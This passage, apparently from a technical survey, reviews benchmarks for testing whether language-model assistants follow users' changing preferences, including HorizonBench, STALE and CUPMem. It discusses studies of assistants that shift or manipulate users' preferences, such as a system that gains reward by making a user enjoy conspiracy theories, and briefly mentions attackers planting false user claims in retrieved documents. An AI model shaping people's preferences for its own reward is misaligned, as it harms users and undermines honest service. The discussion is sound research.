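### When the assistant causes the change

Some changes in preference come from using the assistant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted one model into versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendly, and assigned participants to a version at random.

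In the first session, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had come to like the cold ones. Ratings of the models' helpfulness showed no such trend. Yet after four weeks, people who had used a warm version were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, people who had only one conversation showed no detectable difference a month later.

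Because assignment was random, the models' manner probably caused these differences. Preferences recorded on the first day would have overstated how much people would enjoy a warm assistant a month later. A developer who instead asked about companionship after a month would be recording a wish that the assistant had partly created.

People may not notice such influence, or may not mind it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared an AI adviser that tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances with one that did not. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered a decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable effect on how they rated the adviser. The experiment tested single decisions, not lasting preferences, but it shows that satisfaction ratings can fail to reveal a large influence.

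Whether a model should follow a preference it helped to create is partly a moral question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count when those preferences change. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

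The case for following Alice's present preferences is that she lives with the result and overriding her would be paternalistic. But a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment can gain by changing people's preferences. In another example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 but makes him enjoy them, so each further one scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so the system does best by changing his preferences. Judging every step by his final preferences is even worse, because it ignores his earlier objections.

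Judging a system by people's original preferences seems to remove this incentive, but it can trap them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his tastes, the best policy by that standard is to keep him believing. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the start could keep encouraging the unhealthy thinking he came with. Retraining periodically may not help, since a person kept in one state will ask to stay there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also opposes anchoring people to their past. It cites the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change a person's values substantially, and Richard Pettigrew, who would weigh the values of past, present and expected future selves together.

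Another option is to use the preferences the person would have had without the AI. This allows for growing up, new jobs and changes of mind, but it gives no credit to a tutor who gets someone interested in mathematics. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person would find the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. This rule protects Bob in every state, but often the only action it permits is doing nothing. They conclude that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designer knows every possible preference in advance, so real cases would be harder.

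Kanwal and Tran look instead at how the preference changed. They accept that teachers and health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, and they want limits on manipulation and some assurance that people endorse the change on reflection. This fits ordinary judgement better than a rule that always favours the earlier or the later self. But it is still hard to decide what counts as endorsement when the assistant may have influenced that too.

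Most changes raise no such dispute. If Ines wants longer answers because she started a course, an assistant that gives them to her is keeping up with her needs. But if an assistant writes long answers regardless and she grows used to them, her later choices can be mistaken for proof that it understood her. Scoring a model against later preferences rewards it equally in both cases. To separate the two, a researcher could randomly assign similar people to different assistants and compare their preferences afterwards. Any systematic difference between the groups would measure the assistants' influence. The researcher could also score a model against the choices of people who had used another assistant, since the model had no part in shaping those choices.

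## How to build a test in which preferences change

The simplest test is a time split, with earlier choices for training and later ones for scoring. It can use existing records of real people's choices. However, the records don't show whose preferences changed. Also, if the developer cuts each person's record at a different date, information from the future can get into the training data.

Suppose 10% of preferences reverse between the training period and the test period, and people pick the option they prefer 85% of the time. A model that has learned every old preference but never updates would predict 78% of the later choices correctly (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 15%). A model that also tracked every change would score 85%. Perfect tracking therefore adds only seven points, and harder questions in the test period could also cause a seven-point drop. The non-personalised baseline offers a partial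 check, because harder questions should lower its accuracy too.

Contradictions between earlier and later choices don't identify the changed preferences either, because 61% of them in this example come from ordinary inconsistency.

### How other people's later choices leak into training

A leave-one-out split puts each person's last choice in the test set and all their other choices in the training set. The model never learns from a person's later choices to predict their earlier ones, but it may learn from choices that other people made after the one it is predicting. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem using three users of a system that recommends items such as films. The months below are invented.

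| User | Choices used for training | Choice used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| A | Items that B also rated, January to February | Item X, in March |
| B | The items shared with A, then items shared with C, April to July | One item in August |
| C | Items released after March, several of them shared with B | One item in December |

Many recommender systems look for people with overlapping histories. If user B's history overlaps with both A's and C's, the system infers that A and C have similar tastes. It then uses C's choices to predict what A wanted in March, even if every item C rated came out after A's last rating. It may also recommend some of those items to A. All four models that Ji and colleagues tested recommended items that didn't exist at the time of the test choice. Adding more future data raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others, and it changed which model performed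 best.

The same leak can occur in personalised language models that share reward functions or other components between users. Suppose people in general come to prefer shorter answers over the summer. If the developer ends Ines's training data in May and Tom's in December, the shared part of the model learns the trend from Tom's choices. The model then predicts Ines's choices in June better than any system could have at the time, and its test score overstates how well it follows changes in her preferences.

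An ordinary user split has this flaw too, because it ignores dates. A developer might test on Ines's choices from March using a model trained on other people's choices up to the following December. Ignoring dates does little harm if all the data come from the same few weeks, but a test of changing preferences needs data from a longer period.

The remedy is to use one cut-off date for everybody, with all earlier choices available for training and all later ones reserved for testing. Ji and colleagues also want models to keep learning from new records as they become available along this common timeline. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (Sun, 2023) ranks a full replay as the closest simulation of real use. The system predicts each action in chronological order, then adds that action to its training data. A replay would take little computation for a method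 that fits a few weights per person and much more for one that has to retrain a language model. Of the 88 papers Sun counted from a leading recommender-system conference between 2020 and 2022, 52 used random or leave-one-out splits.

Splitting the data at a common date also makes some people useless for the test, because anyone whose choices all fall on one side of the date can't show a change. In MovieLens, a widely used set of film ratings, many users entered all their ratings in a single day. Even with a clean time split, the developer has to guess whose preferences changed. Most benchmarks of changing preferences avoid this guesswork by using invented users with scripted changes.

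### How HorizonBench puts a change into a user's history

Li and colleagues point out that the same real history can fit several different sequences of preferences. Their generator for HorizonBench therefore sets what a simulated user prefers on each date before it generates any conversations.

1. Create the user. The generator gives a simulated person a profile, social connections and a set of preferences. Each preference has attributes, such as the structure or tone of a reply, and each attribute has a current value. Links join related preferences, so that diet affects the choice of restaurant, which in turn affects plans with friends.
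2. Change some linked preferences. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing preferences. When it does, the generator selects two to five linked preferences, and a language model writes one event that could change all of them, with a new value and a reason for each.
3. Mention the event. A short conversation refers to the event without giving the new values.
4. Continue the history. Language models write the later conversations to fit the updated preferences, and some of these conversations reveal a new value. The whole history covers six months.
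5. Ask a question later. Once a preference has gone 30 days without being expressed, the generator can write a conversation in which the best reply depends on it.
6. Write five replies. One fits the current value. A language model proposes four contrasting values for the others, and the old value replaces one of these if the preference has changed.
7. Remove easy questions. Five language models try to answer without the full history, and the question survives only if all five get it wrong.

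Of 45,006 candidate questions, 4,245 survived, with 2,484 about changed preferences and 1,761 about unchanged ones.

In step 2 the model writes the event to justify a change the generator has already chosen, so the new value may not follow from the event. To check this, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the old value and what the user had said about the event, and asked them to choose the new value from the item's five values. The majority chose the intended value for 52 of 60 items. A correct answer also requires the reply to express its value clearly. Two language models, reading one reply at a time, named the intended value about 82% of the time. If these two failures were independent, a careful reader who had found the right evidence would answer about 71% of the changed items correctly. Comparing five replies side by side is probably easier than judging one alone, so the highest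 achievable accuracy may be above 71%, but it is unlikely to be 100%.

Step 4 mixes two kinds of question. In a sample of 200 changed items, 91 had histories with a later conversation that expressed the new preference. A model can answer these items by finding the most recent evidence. For the other 109, the life event was the only evidence, so the model had to infer the new preference. A single accuracy figure for all 200 would not show which of these two tasks a model can do.

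Because the generator records every change, Li and colleagues can also alter one feature of a history while leaving the rest alone. They rewrote only the turns that express preferences, making them more or less explicit, and shortened the time since the preference was last expressed to two weeks or less. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user states the change. A model that fails on the original history but succeeds with the added sentence can use an updated preference but has trouble inferring one.

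### One item from start to finish

Mei Ling Chen is a simulated user who runs a traditional Asian restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. Her history has 75 conversations totalling about 370,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

In September she talks to the assistant about a breakup. She wants someone to listen, not lecture. When the assistant uses an image from calligraphy, she asks for more stories like that, and she later says the imagery helped. The generator records that, for emotional support, she prefers replies structured as stories in a calm, reflective tone.

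In October a fire damages the restaurant and the community helps to rebuild it. The generator changes her preferred tone from calm to joyful and makes her prefer action steps first. In November she wins a national heritage award, and the generator changes her preferred tone to steady and confident. By the end of November it has also changed her preferred structure from storytelling to a step-by-step plan.

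On 4 December she is preparing for a live radio debate about rezoning her neighbourhood. After a few turns she says she is still shaky and asks for a boost of confidence. The five possible replies are:

- a story in which she walks towards City Hall at dawn, which fits her old preference;
- three steps for the next day, including an opening line and a rehearsal method, which is the correct answer;
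- a series of questions for her to reflect on;
- a quick list of tips on posture, pauses and where to look;
- an invitation to breathe, with sympathy for the pressure she is under.

All five replies would be reasonable for some user, so the model has to use her history to choose. A model that searches that history for how she likes to be comforted would find the September conversation and might well choose the story.

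The item also shows how hard it is to isolate a change of preference. The September conversation was about grief after a breakup, and the December one is about a debate the next day. Many people would want stories in the first situation and a plan in the second without any change in their preferences, so a model could choose the plan because it suits the occasion. The filter in step 7 limits this shortcut, since five models without the full history all failed to choose the plan. But passing the filter doesn't show that the user's preference has changed lastingly, because the two situations still differ.

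### Two measures and what they miss

HorizonBench has two measures of whether models rely on outdated preferences, in addition to accuracy:

outdated share = wrong answers that pick the old preference / all wrong answers

gap = accuracy on changed items − accuracy on unchanged items

With five options, four are wrong, so the outdated share would be 25% if errors were spread evenly. A higher share suggests that the model favours the old preference over the other wrong options. A negative gap means that the model does worse when preferences have changed.

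The outdated share does not measure how often the model is wrong. Suppose two models each answer 100 changed items that include the old preference as an option.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 10 |
| Answers that pick the old preference | 20 | 27 |
| Other wrong answers | 30 | 63 |
| Outdated share of wrong answers | 40% | 30% |
| Outdated share of all answers | 20% | 27% |

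A larger share of Model 1's wrong answers are outdated, yet a user would get an outdated reply from it less often. The share of all answers that are outdated better reflects what users experience, while the share of wrong answers that are outdated is more useful for understanding why the model fails.

The 25% reference also assumes that a model that knows nothing about the user would choose each of the four wrong replies equally often. It may not, because the old value was once part of the user's own profile, while a language model invented the others to contrast with the correct one. Averaged over the same 25 models, the outdated share was 38.2% on items written by OpenAI's o3 and 24.6% on items written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so it evidently depends on how the generator writes the histories and replies. A better reference would be how often models choose the old value when they haven't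 seen any evidence of it. The five filter models' answers might supply this, because all five models were wrong on every surviving item. The outdated share can also be measured on only part of the benchmark, because only 1,492 of the 2,484 changed items include the old value among the options.

A model can fail without showing a gap. One that guesses at random scores 20% on both kinds of item, so its gap is zero. A model that misses half the real changes and wrongly infers changes in half the stable preferences also has a gap of zero. The filter keeps questions whose correct answer looks unappealing without the history, which pushes weak models below 20% on both kinds of item and leaves little room for a gap to appear. The two kinds of item may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to change.

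When a question tests a preference that hasn't changed, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model forgot the preference or wrongly treated it as changed. A developer could distinguish these errors by adding an option that a model might choose if it gave too much weight to a recent event. For example, after Ines starts her statistics course, a question about tone could include a formal, academic reply, even though she still likes a casual one.

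### Changes that the user states

Preference changes are easier to test when the user announces them, because nobody has to argue about whether the change follows from a life event. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICF-Bench, a set of 2,000 multi-turn dialogues for testing in-context forgetting, which means disregarding information that should no longer count while still using the rest of the conversation. In one of its tasks, the user explicitly reverses an earlier preference. However, a model can pass by following the latest statement, without inferring anything about the person.

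The answer format affects what such a test reveals. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on this task with and without multiple-choice options. Its accuracy was nearly the same in both formats, but 82.1% of its errors repeated an old preference when it wrote its own answers, compared with 29.4% when it chose from options. Multiple choice can therefore hide a reliance on old information, so HorizonBench's outdated share might understate the problem. However, the two percentages have different baselines. The conversation contains few values for a preference besides the old and current ones, so a model that writes a wrong answer is likely to repeat an old value, while a list of options includes other wrong answers.

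Guo and colleagues also built their own benchmark, which sorts each answer into four classes: the current value, an old value of the same preference, a value that belongs to a different preference, and anything else. If a user has switched from gluten-free to Mediterranean meals, answering "gluten-free" is an update failure, while answering with a kind of music is a mix-up between preferences. The benchmark has two controls that could be used in other tests. One compares a history full of updates with an equally long history with none, to separate the effect of changes from the effect of length. In the other, used with long operational logs, the model is given the current state and asked the same question. A model that still fails has a problem other than keeping track of updates.

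### Memories that have lapsed without anyone saying so

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that users don't announce. It calls a conflict implicit if a user's new remark makes an earlier belief about them invalid but the user never says so. In the simpler kind, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions a new lease and utilities in Portland. In the harder kind, a change in one fact undermines another. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions having broken a leg, which makes cycling a poor suggestion for this week's commute.

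Building the benchmark took four steps. First, a language model writes a profile and an early remark that clearly supports one belief. The second step produces a later remark that undermines the belief without mentioning it. A model judge then checks that both remarks are plausible, that they conflict, and that the conflict isn't obvious from the wording. The last step turns each remark into a conversation and places both conversations among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. Human experts reviewed and edited the resulting 400 scenarios.

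Each scenario has three questions, which the cycling example illustrates:

| What the question tests | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the change | Does the user still commute by bicycle? | Points out that the injury rules this out for now |
| Whether it resists a false assumption | The user rides every day, so can you plan the bike's maintenance? | Corrects the assumption before helping |
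| Whether it acts on the change unprompted | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests something other than cycling |

HorizonBench's questions most resemble the last row, because the user simply asks for help. The other two rows help locate a failure. A model may correctly identify that the user can't cycle and still write the maintenance plan because the request implied that the user cycles.

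Many of these scenarios change the user's circumstances, not their tastes. The user with the broken leg may like cycling as much as ever and will probably return to it, so deleting the preference would be a mistake. Some of the intended inferences are also doubtful. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in a boot, and the model is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could be on a long visit to Arizona, and a sensible assistant might ask whether they have moved.

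The larger weakness is that every scenario contains a change. A system that treated every old memory as outdated would do well on the first two questions, and the test would never penalise its mistakes. Each scenario needs a second version in which a similar remark leaves the old belief intact. In the cyclist's second version, "I broke my leg playing basketball yesterday" could become "I played basketball yesterday". A model that treats the cycling memory as outdated in both versions has failed to distinguish the injury from an ordinary remark.

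### Changes of context and planted evidence

A user can also want something different today while keeping the same lasting preference. *PairPref* (2026) isolates this case by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation. The model should follow the preference in one situation and set it aside in the other. It chooses among the same four replies both times: one that follows the preference, one that departs from it and says so, one that departs from it without saying so, and one that answers an unrelated request.

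*PairPref* tests whether a model makes exceptions to a preference when it should. A test of changing preferences could add a later question that returns to the original kind of situation. A model that has treated the exception as a permanent change will get this question wrong.

An attacker can also plant false claims about the user in the web pages, shared files and program output that an assistant reads. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant whose user likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, the assistant encounters a statement that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, or may want brevity only in short daily meetings. The statement may also be sarcasm after a long answer, or an attacker may have planted it in a document the assistant retrieved.

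Their benchmark of simulated users separates histories into groups. In one group, users' preferences never change, so any update is an error. Another contains real changes that are sudden, gradual, recurring or dependent on context. Others contain planted claims or harmless noise, such as typing errors and sarcasm. This design exposes a system that looks secure only because it doesn't update, or one that adapts quickly because it treats all its input as true.

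### How long the model takes to recover

A test needs to measure recovery time to show how long a user keeps getting outdated answers after a preference changes. Recovery time is the number of interactions between the first evidence of the change and the point at which the model reliably follows the new preference. A single question asked some weeks after the change can't measure this. Counting from the change itself would be unfair, because a model can't respond to something the user hasn't yet revealed.

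A developer has to ask about the preference repeatedly without giving the answer away. They can save a copy of the conversation after each interaction, ask the test question in the copy, and continue from the original. Chao and colleagues similarly send their three questions separately so that one can't influence the answer to another.

The developer also has to decide what counts as recovery. Counting the first correct answer is too lenient. Suppose a model still follows the old preference but matches the new one by accident 10% of the time. If its answers are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one correct answer in ten questions, but less than a 1% chance of three in a row. A model that has recovered and is right 90% of the time needs about four questions on average to get three in a row, so requiring three in a row adds little delay.

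Some models won't recover for every user before the test ends, and leaving out the users for whom they don't makes the average recovery time look too short. Suppose a model recovers after an average of 4 interactions for 60 users but doesn't recover within 20 interactions for the other 40. The average is 4 if those 40 are left out, and at least 10.4 if they are counted as 20, a lower bound. It is clearer to report the share of users for whom the model has recovered within 5, 10 and 20 interactions.

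Recovery also depends on the kind of evidence. A model should adapt at once when a user explicitly states a new preference, but it should take longer when the only evidence is that the user chose a few longer answers over shorter ones. The test should report these cases separately, because an average of the two would not describe either. If a change recurs, such as a busy season each year, the test should also measure recovery the second time, since a model that has retained information from the first should adapt faster.

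### How often the model updates without a reason

A model can shorten its recovery time by reacting to everything. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the memory system that favoured recent evidence recovered fastest and also made the most false updates. Recovery time therefore needs to appear next to the false-update rate:

false-update rate = unchanged preferences the model wrongly revises / unchanged preferences it served correctly before

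The denominator leaves out preferences the model never learned, since it can't wrongly revise those. As with recovery, a single odd answer doesn't show that the model has revised a preference it had learned, so the test should query it more than once. The test should also compare the result with one from a history in which nothing suggested a change, because any model gives some inconsistent answers. Separate rates for noise, temporary requests, planted claims and real changes to related preferences would show what misleads the model.

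If preferences change more often in a test than in real use, false updates can look rarer than they would be in use. Suppose a model catches 90% of real changes and wrongly revises 10% of unchanged preferences. In a test with 50 changed and 50 unchanged preferences, it makes 45 correct updates and 5 false ones, so 90% of its updates are right. If only 10 preferences in 100 have changed, the same model makes 9 correct updates and 9 false ones, so half of its updates are wrong.

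## What tests of changing preferences have found

Language models often answer with a preference that the user has replaced, but how often they do so depends heavily on the test. HorizonBench produces some of the lowest scores. In the November 2026 version, Li and colleagues gave 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the full histories of simulated users. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, picked the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time. The models averaged 26.3%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. None of the models is newer than February 2026.

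| Model | Changed preferences | Unchanged preferences | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 54.8% | −3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 45.3% | −6.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.8% | 33.6% | −1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.9% | 25.7% | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 12.2% | 15.4% | −3.2 |
| Average of all 25 | 25.1% | 27.9% | −2.7 |

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they chose wrongly and the old preference was among the options, they picked it 29.2% of the time on average, and every model picked it more often than the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread.

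### Why scores fall below the guessing rate

A model can score below 20% because of how the questions were filtered. The filter kept only questions that five models got wrong without the full history, so the right reply usually looks less suitable than another. A model that ignores the history and picks the most suitable-looking reply will therefore do worse than one that picks at random.

Suppose a model finds and uses the right evidence for a share c of the questions and otherwise goes by appearances, which gives the right reply with probability a. Its accuracy is

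c + (1 − c) × a

With c = 10% and a = 5%, the model scores 14.5%, close to GPT-5's result. This score is below chance even though the model used the history for one question in ten.

The scores depend on how strict the filter is. When Li and colleagues also kept questions that only three or four of the five filter models got wrong, average accuracy was 38.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an assistant would give a real user the wrong kind of answer, because the strict filter discarded more than 90% of the candidate questions.

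### How much of the failure comes from the change

The models got 72% of questions about unchanged preferences wrong and 75% of those about changed ones. If the two kinds of question were otherwise equally hard, the change itself would account for only about one in 28 of the errors on changed preferences. The models mostly struggled to find a preference, changed or not, in a long history and to recognise the reply that fits it.

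The gap is small but probably not due to sampling error. All 25 models answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be. Li and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the simulated users, which gave a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.2 points. The gap also remained when they excluded the four models that had also served as filters. A strict filter could have hidden a larger gap by lowering all scores, but the gap was still only 2.5 points with the looser filter. In shorter histories where the user had expressed the preference within the past two weeks, the gap was 5.7 points. However, only 233 of those questions concerned a changed preference, so a single model's accuracy on them has a standard error of about three points.

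The evidence that models favour the old preference is less consistent. Nearly all of the excess over 25% comes from the histories written by OpenAI's o3. The outdated share was 25.7% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below 25% in those by Gemini 3 Flash.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the o3 histories so that users expressed their preferences either more openly or only through hints. Average accuracy barely changed, from 27.0% originally to 27.9% with open wording and 26.4% with hints. But the share of errors that reflected outdated preferences rose from 38.2% to 49.7% with open wording and 58.8% with hints. Li and colleagues suggest that open wording makes the old preference as noticeable as the new one, and that hints make the new one harder to infer. Because opposite rewrites both raised this share, the rewriting may also have changed something else in the histories.

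In the o3 histories, models did worse when a user had expressed the new preference more often than the old one, which is the opposite of what one would expect. They were correct 20.8% of the time, compared with 34.4% when the old preference was more frequent. The Claude histories showed a smaller difference in the same direction, and the Gemini histories showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' choices are largely independent of frequency, but a difference of nearly 14 points suggests that the two groups of questions differ in some other way.

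### Showing the models only the relevant conversations

A model can answer wrongly because it missed the evidence or because it drew the wrong conclusion from it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any that later expressed the new preference. The typical history shrank from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user says that the preference has changed and states the new one.

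This experiment used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table gives percentages of all answers. The last row comes from a memory test. Each model wrote notes of up to 400 words on the relevant conversations, with an instruction to record any changed preference, and then answered from the notes.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra, correct | GPT-6 Astra, old preference | Gemini 4 Argon, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, old preference |
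|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| The same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |
| Its own notes on them | 21.5% | 35.0% | 42.0% | 31.5% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Stating the change in preference added 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). This is better evidence of a failure to update than the 2.7-point gap, because the questions and replies stay the same and only the user's statement differs. The gains were not limited to the o3 histories, since stating the change added 24 and 16 points respectively on questions from the Gemini 3 Flash histories.

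The added sentence names the new value, so a model might choose a reply just by matching words. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the sentence with a paraphrase that avoided those words and, separately, with an irrelevant remark about clearing out an email inbox. They could write the paraphrase for 195 of the questions. GPT-6 Astra gained 16.9 points from the paraphrase and nothing from the irrelevant remark, which supports their conclusion. Gemini 4 Argon gained 6.7 points from the paraphrase and 4.6 from the irrelevant remark. For that model, much of the apparent benefit of stating the change could come from adding any sentence, or from chance.

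GPT-6 Astra also got half the questions wrong after the user had stated the new preference, so failure to infer the change cannot explain those errors. Unclear replies cannot explain most of them either, because GPT-6 Astra identified the intended value of 82% of the replies when shown them one at a time. It seems to have recognised the user's preference but chosen a reply that did not match it, perhaps because that reply suited the immediate situation better. The filter selects for questions with such an alternative.

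Results also differ between the two kinds of changed preference. For 109 of the 200 questions, the life event was the only sign of the change. GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2% of these correctly, and 46.8% once the user had stated the change. For the other 91, the user had expressed the new preference in a later conversation, and the model's accuracy rose from 35.2% to 51.6% once the user had stated the change. The model therefore often missed the new preference even when the user had expressed it and there were only a few conversations to read.

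### Why similarity search misses the life event

Many assistants search a user's past conversations instead of reading all of them. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns chosen by different methods, and tested five models on the 2,484 questions about changed preferences. One method, BM25, scores each turn by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Another converts text into lists of numbers with a neural network and picks the turns whose numbers are closest to the question's, so it can match meaning as well as wording. A third takes the ten most recent turns.

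| Model | Full history | Shared words | Similar meaning | Most recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 42.2% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 24.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 17.5% | 17.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 15.2% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 14.1% |

Every kind of selection lowered accuracy for every model. The case of Mei Ling, a simulated restaurant owner who asks for a boost of confidence before a radio debate, shows why. Her September conversation about a breakup concerns comfort and encouragement, so a search that ranks turns by their resemblance to her request will put it ahead of her October conversation about the restaurant fire. The fire changed how she likes to be encouraged, but she doesn't mention that in the October conversation.

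Li and colleagues' generator records which conversation contains each event, so they could check how often the word search retrieved the right one. It did so for 18.5% of the questions, while the same number of turns drawn at random would have included that conversation for 22.1%. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a memory system for this problem, points out that an outdated memory can stay highly relevant to a question and so keep being retrieved. A better similarity measure might therefore return the old preference even more reliably.

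Better search alone would not be enough. GPT-6 Astra reached 27% when it was given only the relevant conversations, which amounts to a perfect search. The system also has to work out what the event implies, either when the event arrives or when the user asks.

Existing memory systems did not do this on HorizonBench. GPT-4.1 was 19.9% accurate with Mem0, which uses a language model to extract memories as conversations arrive, and 19.3% accurate with the full history. GPT-4.1 may be too weak for a better memory to make a visible difference, but in the note-taking test in the earlier table, notes did worse even with stronger models. Gemini 4 Argon lost 16 points by relying on its own notes. It wrote them before seeing the question, and a short note about a fire is unlikely to mention how the fire affects the tone of a pep talk.

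The column for the most recent turns raises doubts about the questions themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 got 42.8% right with the last ten turns, more than twice the guessing rate. Ten turns are about a third of an average conversation, and by design the user has not expressed the tested preference for at least 30 days. The turns may have shown related preferences that changed in the same event. The replies may also contain cues to the right answer. The right reply is the assistant's original turn in the generated conversation, and the wrong ones are rewrites of it, so a model might identify the reply that continues the conversation most naturally. The filter removes questions on which its five models detected such a cue, but other models may detect different ones.

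The ranking of the models adds to this doubt. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, outscored GPT-5 by 19 points overall and ranked first of the 25 models on the histories with openly worded preferences, with 68.2%. Running every model without any history would show how much of each score depends on the history. The experiment with the added sentence is less affected by this problem, because any clue in the replies was present both with and without that sentence.

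### Whether the intended answers are fair

Some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous event. When three annotators checked 60 questions, at least two of them chose the intended new value for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 70%. Their task was easier than the models' because they read one short conversation instead of a book-length history. Li and colleagues consider human accuracy on full histories impractical to measure.

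Ambiguous events do not explain the low scores of the 25 older models. On the 42 questions for which all three annotators chose the intended value, these models averaged 29.9%, hardly better than on the whole benchmark, and 29.8% of their errors were outdated answers.

The newer models' scores differed widely on the same 42 clear questions. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra got 14 right and Gemini 4 Argon got 32 (76%). With only the relevant conversations and the change stated, which gives away the answer, they got 24 and 35, a gain of only three for Gemini 4 Argon. Its 76% is also not far below the 82% of replies whose intended value it could name in isolation. With only 42 questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, but the results weaken Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models they tested lack the ability to work out what a user wants now, since Gemini 4 Argon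 appears to lack much less of that ability than GPT-6 Astra, which appears to lack much of it.

When Gemini 4 Argon fails, it is still biased towards old preferences. Over the 200 questions, with the full history, 53% of its errors and 41% of GPT-6 Astra's picked the old preference, compared with an average of 29% for the older models.

### When a new fact rules out an old belief

Results are similar on STALE, the benchmark with the cyclist who breaks a leg, where the changes are easier to deduce. The table shows results that Chao and colleagues published in May 2026. In each pair of figures, the first is for new evidence about the same fact, such as a lease in another city, and the second is for a change that undermines a different belief, such as the broken leg.

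| System | Recognises the change | Resists a false assumption | Acts on it unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
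| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always identified a belief as out of date. When a request assumed that the same belief was still true, the model usually complied. Users rarely ask an assistant whether its memory is current, but they often make requests with built-in assumptions, so scores on direct questions probably overstate how well a model handles outdated beliefs in ordinary use.

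Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tried, to see where the new evidence got lost. When they asked directly about the old belief, the new evidence was among the 20 retrieved memories in 77.5% of cases. This is much better than retrieval on HorizonBench, probably because a broken leg is closer in meaning to a commute than a fire is to a tone of voice. But the old evidence ranked first in 88.2% of cases, and even when the new evidence was retrieved, the answer was wrong 56.1% of the time. Earlier, when the new evidence arrived, LightMem had often found the conflicting old memory, but it flagged only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update.

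CUPMem, their own prototype, makes that decision a separate step. When a conversation ends, it

1. extracts anything that might alter what is true of the user;
2. looks for older memories the change could affect, including ones in other areas of life, so that an injury leads it to check the user's routines;
3. asks a language model whether to keep each one, mark it as outdated, replace it or mark the current state as unknown;
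4. lets later answers rely only on memories that are still current.

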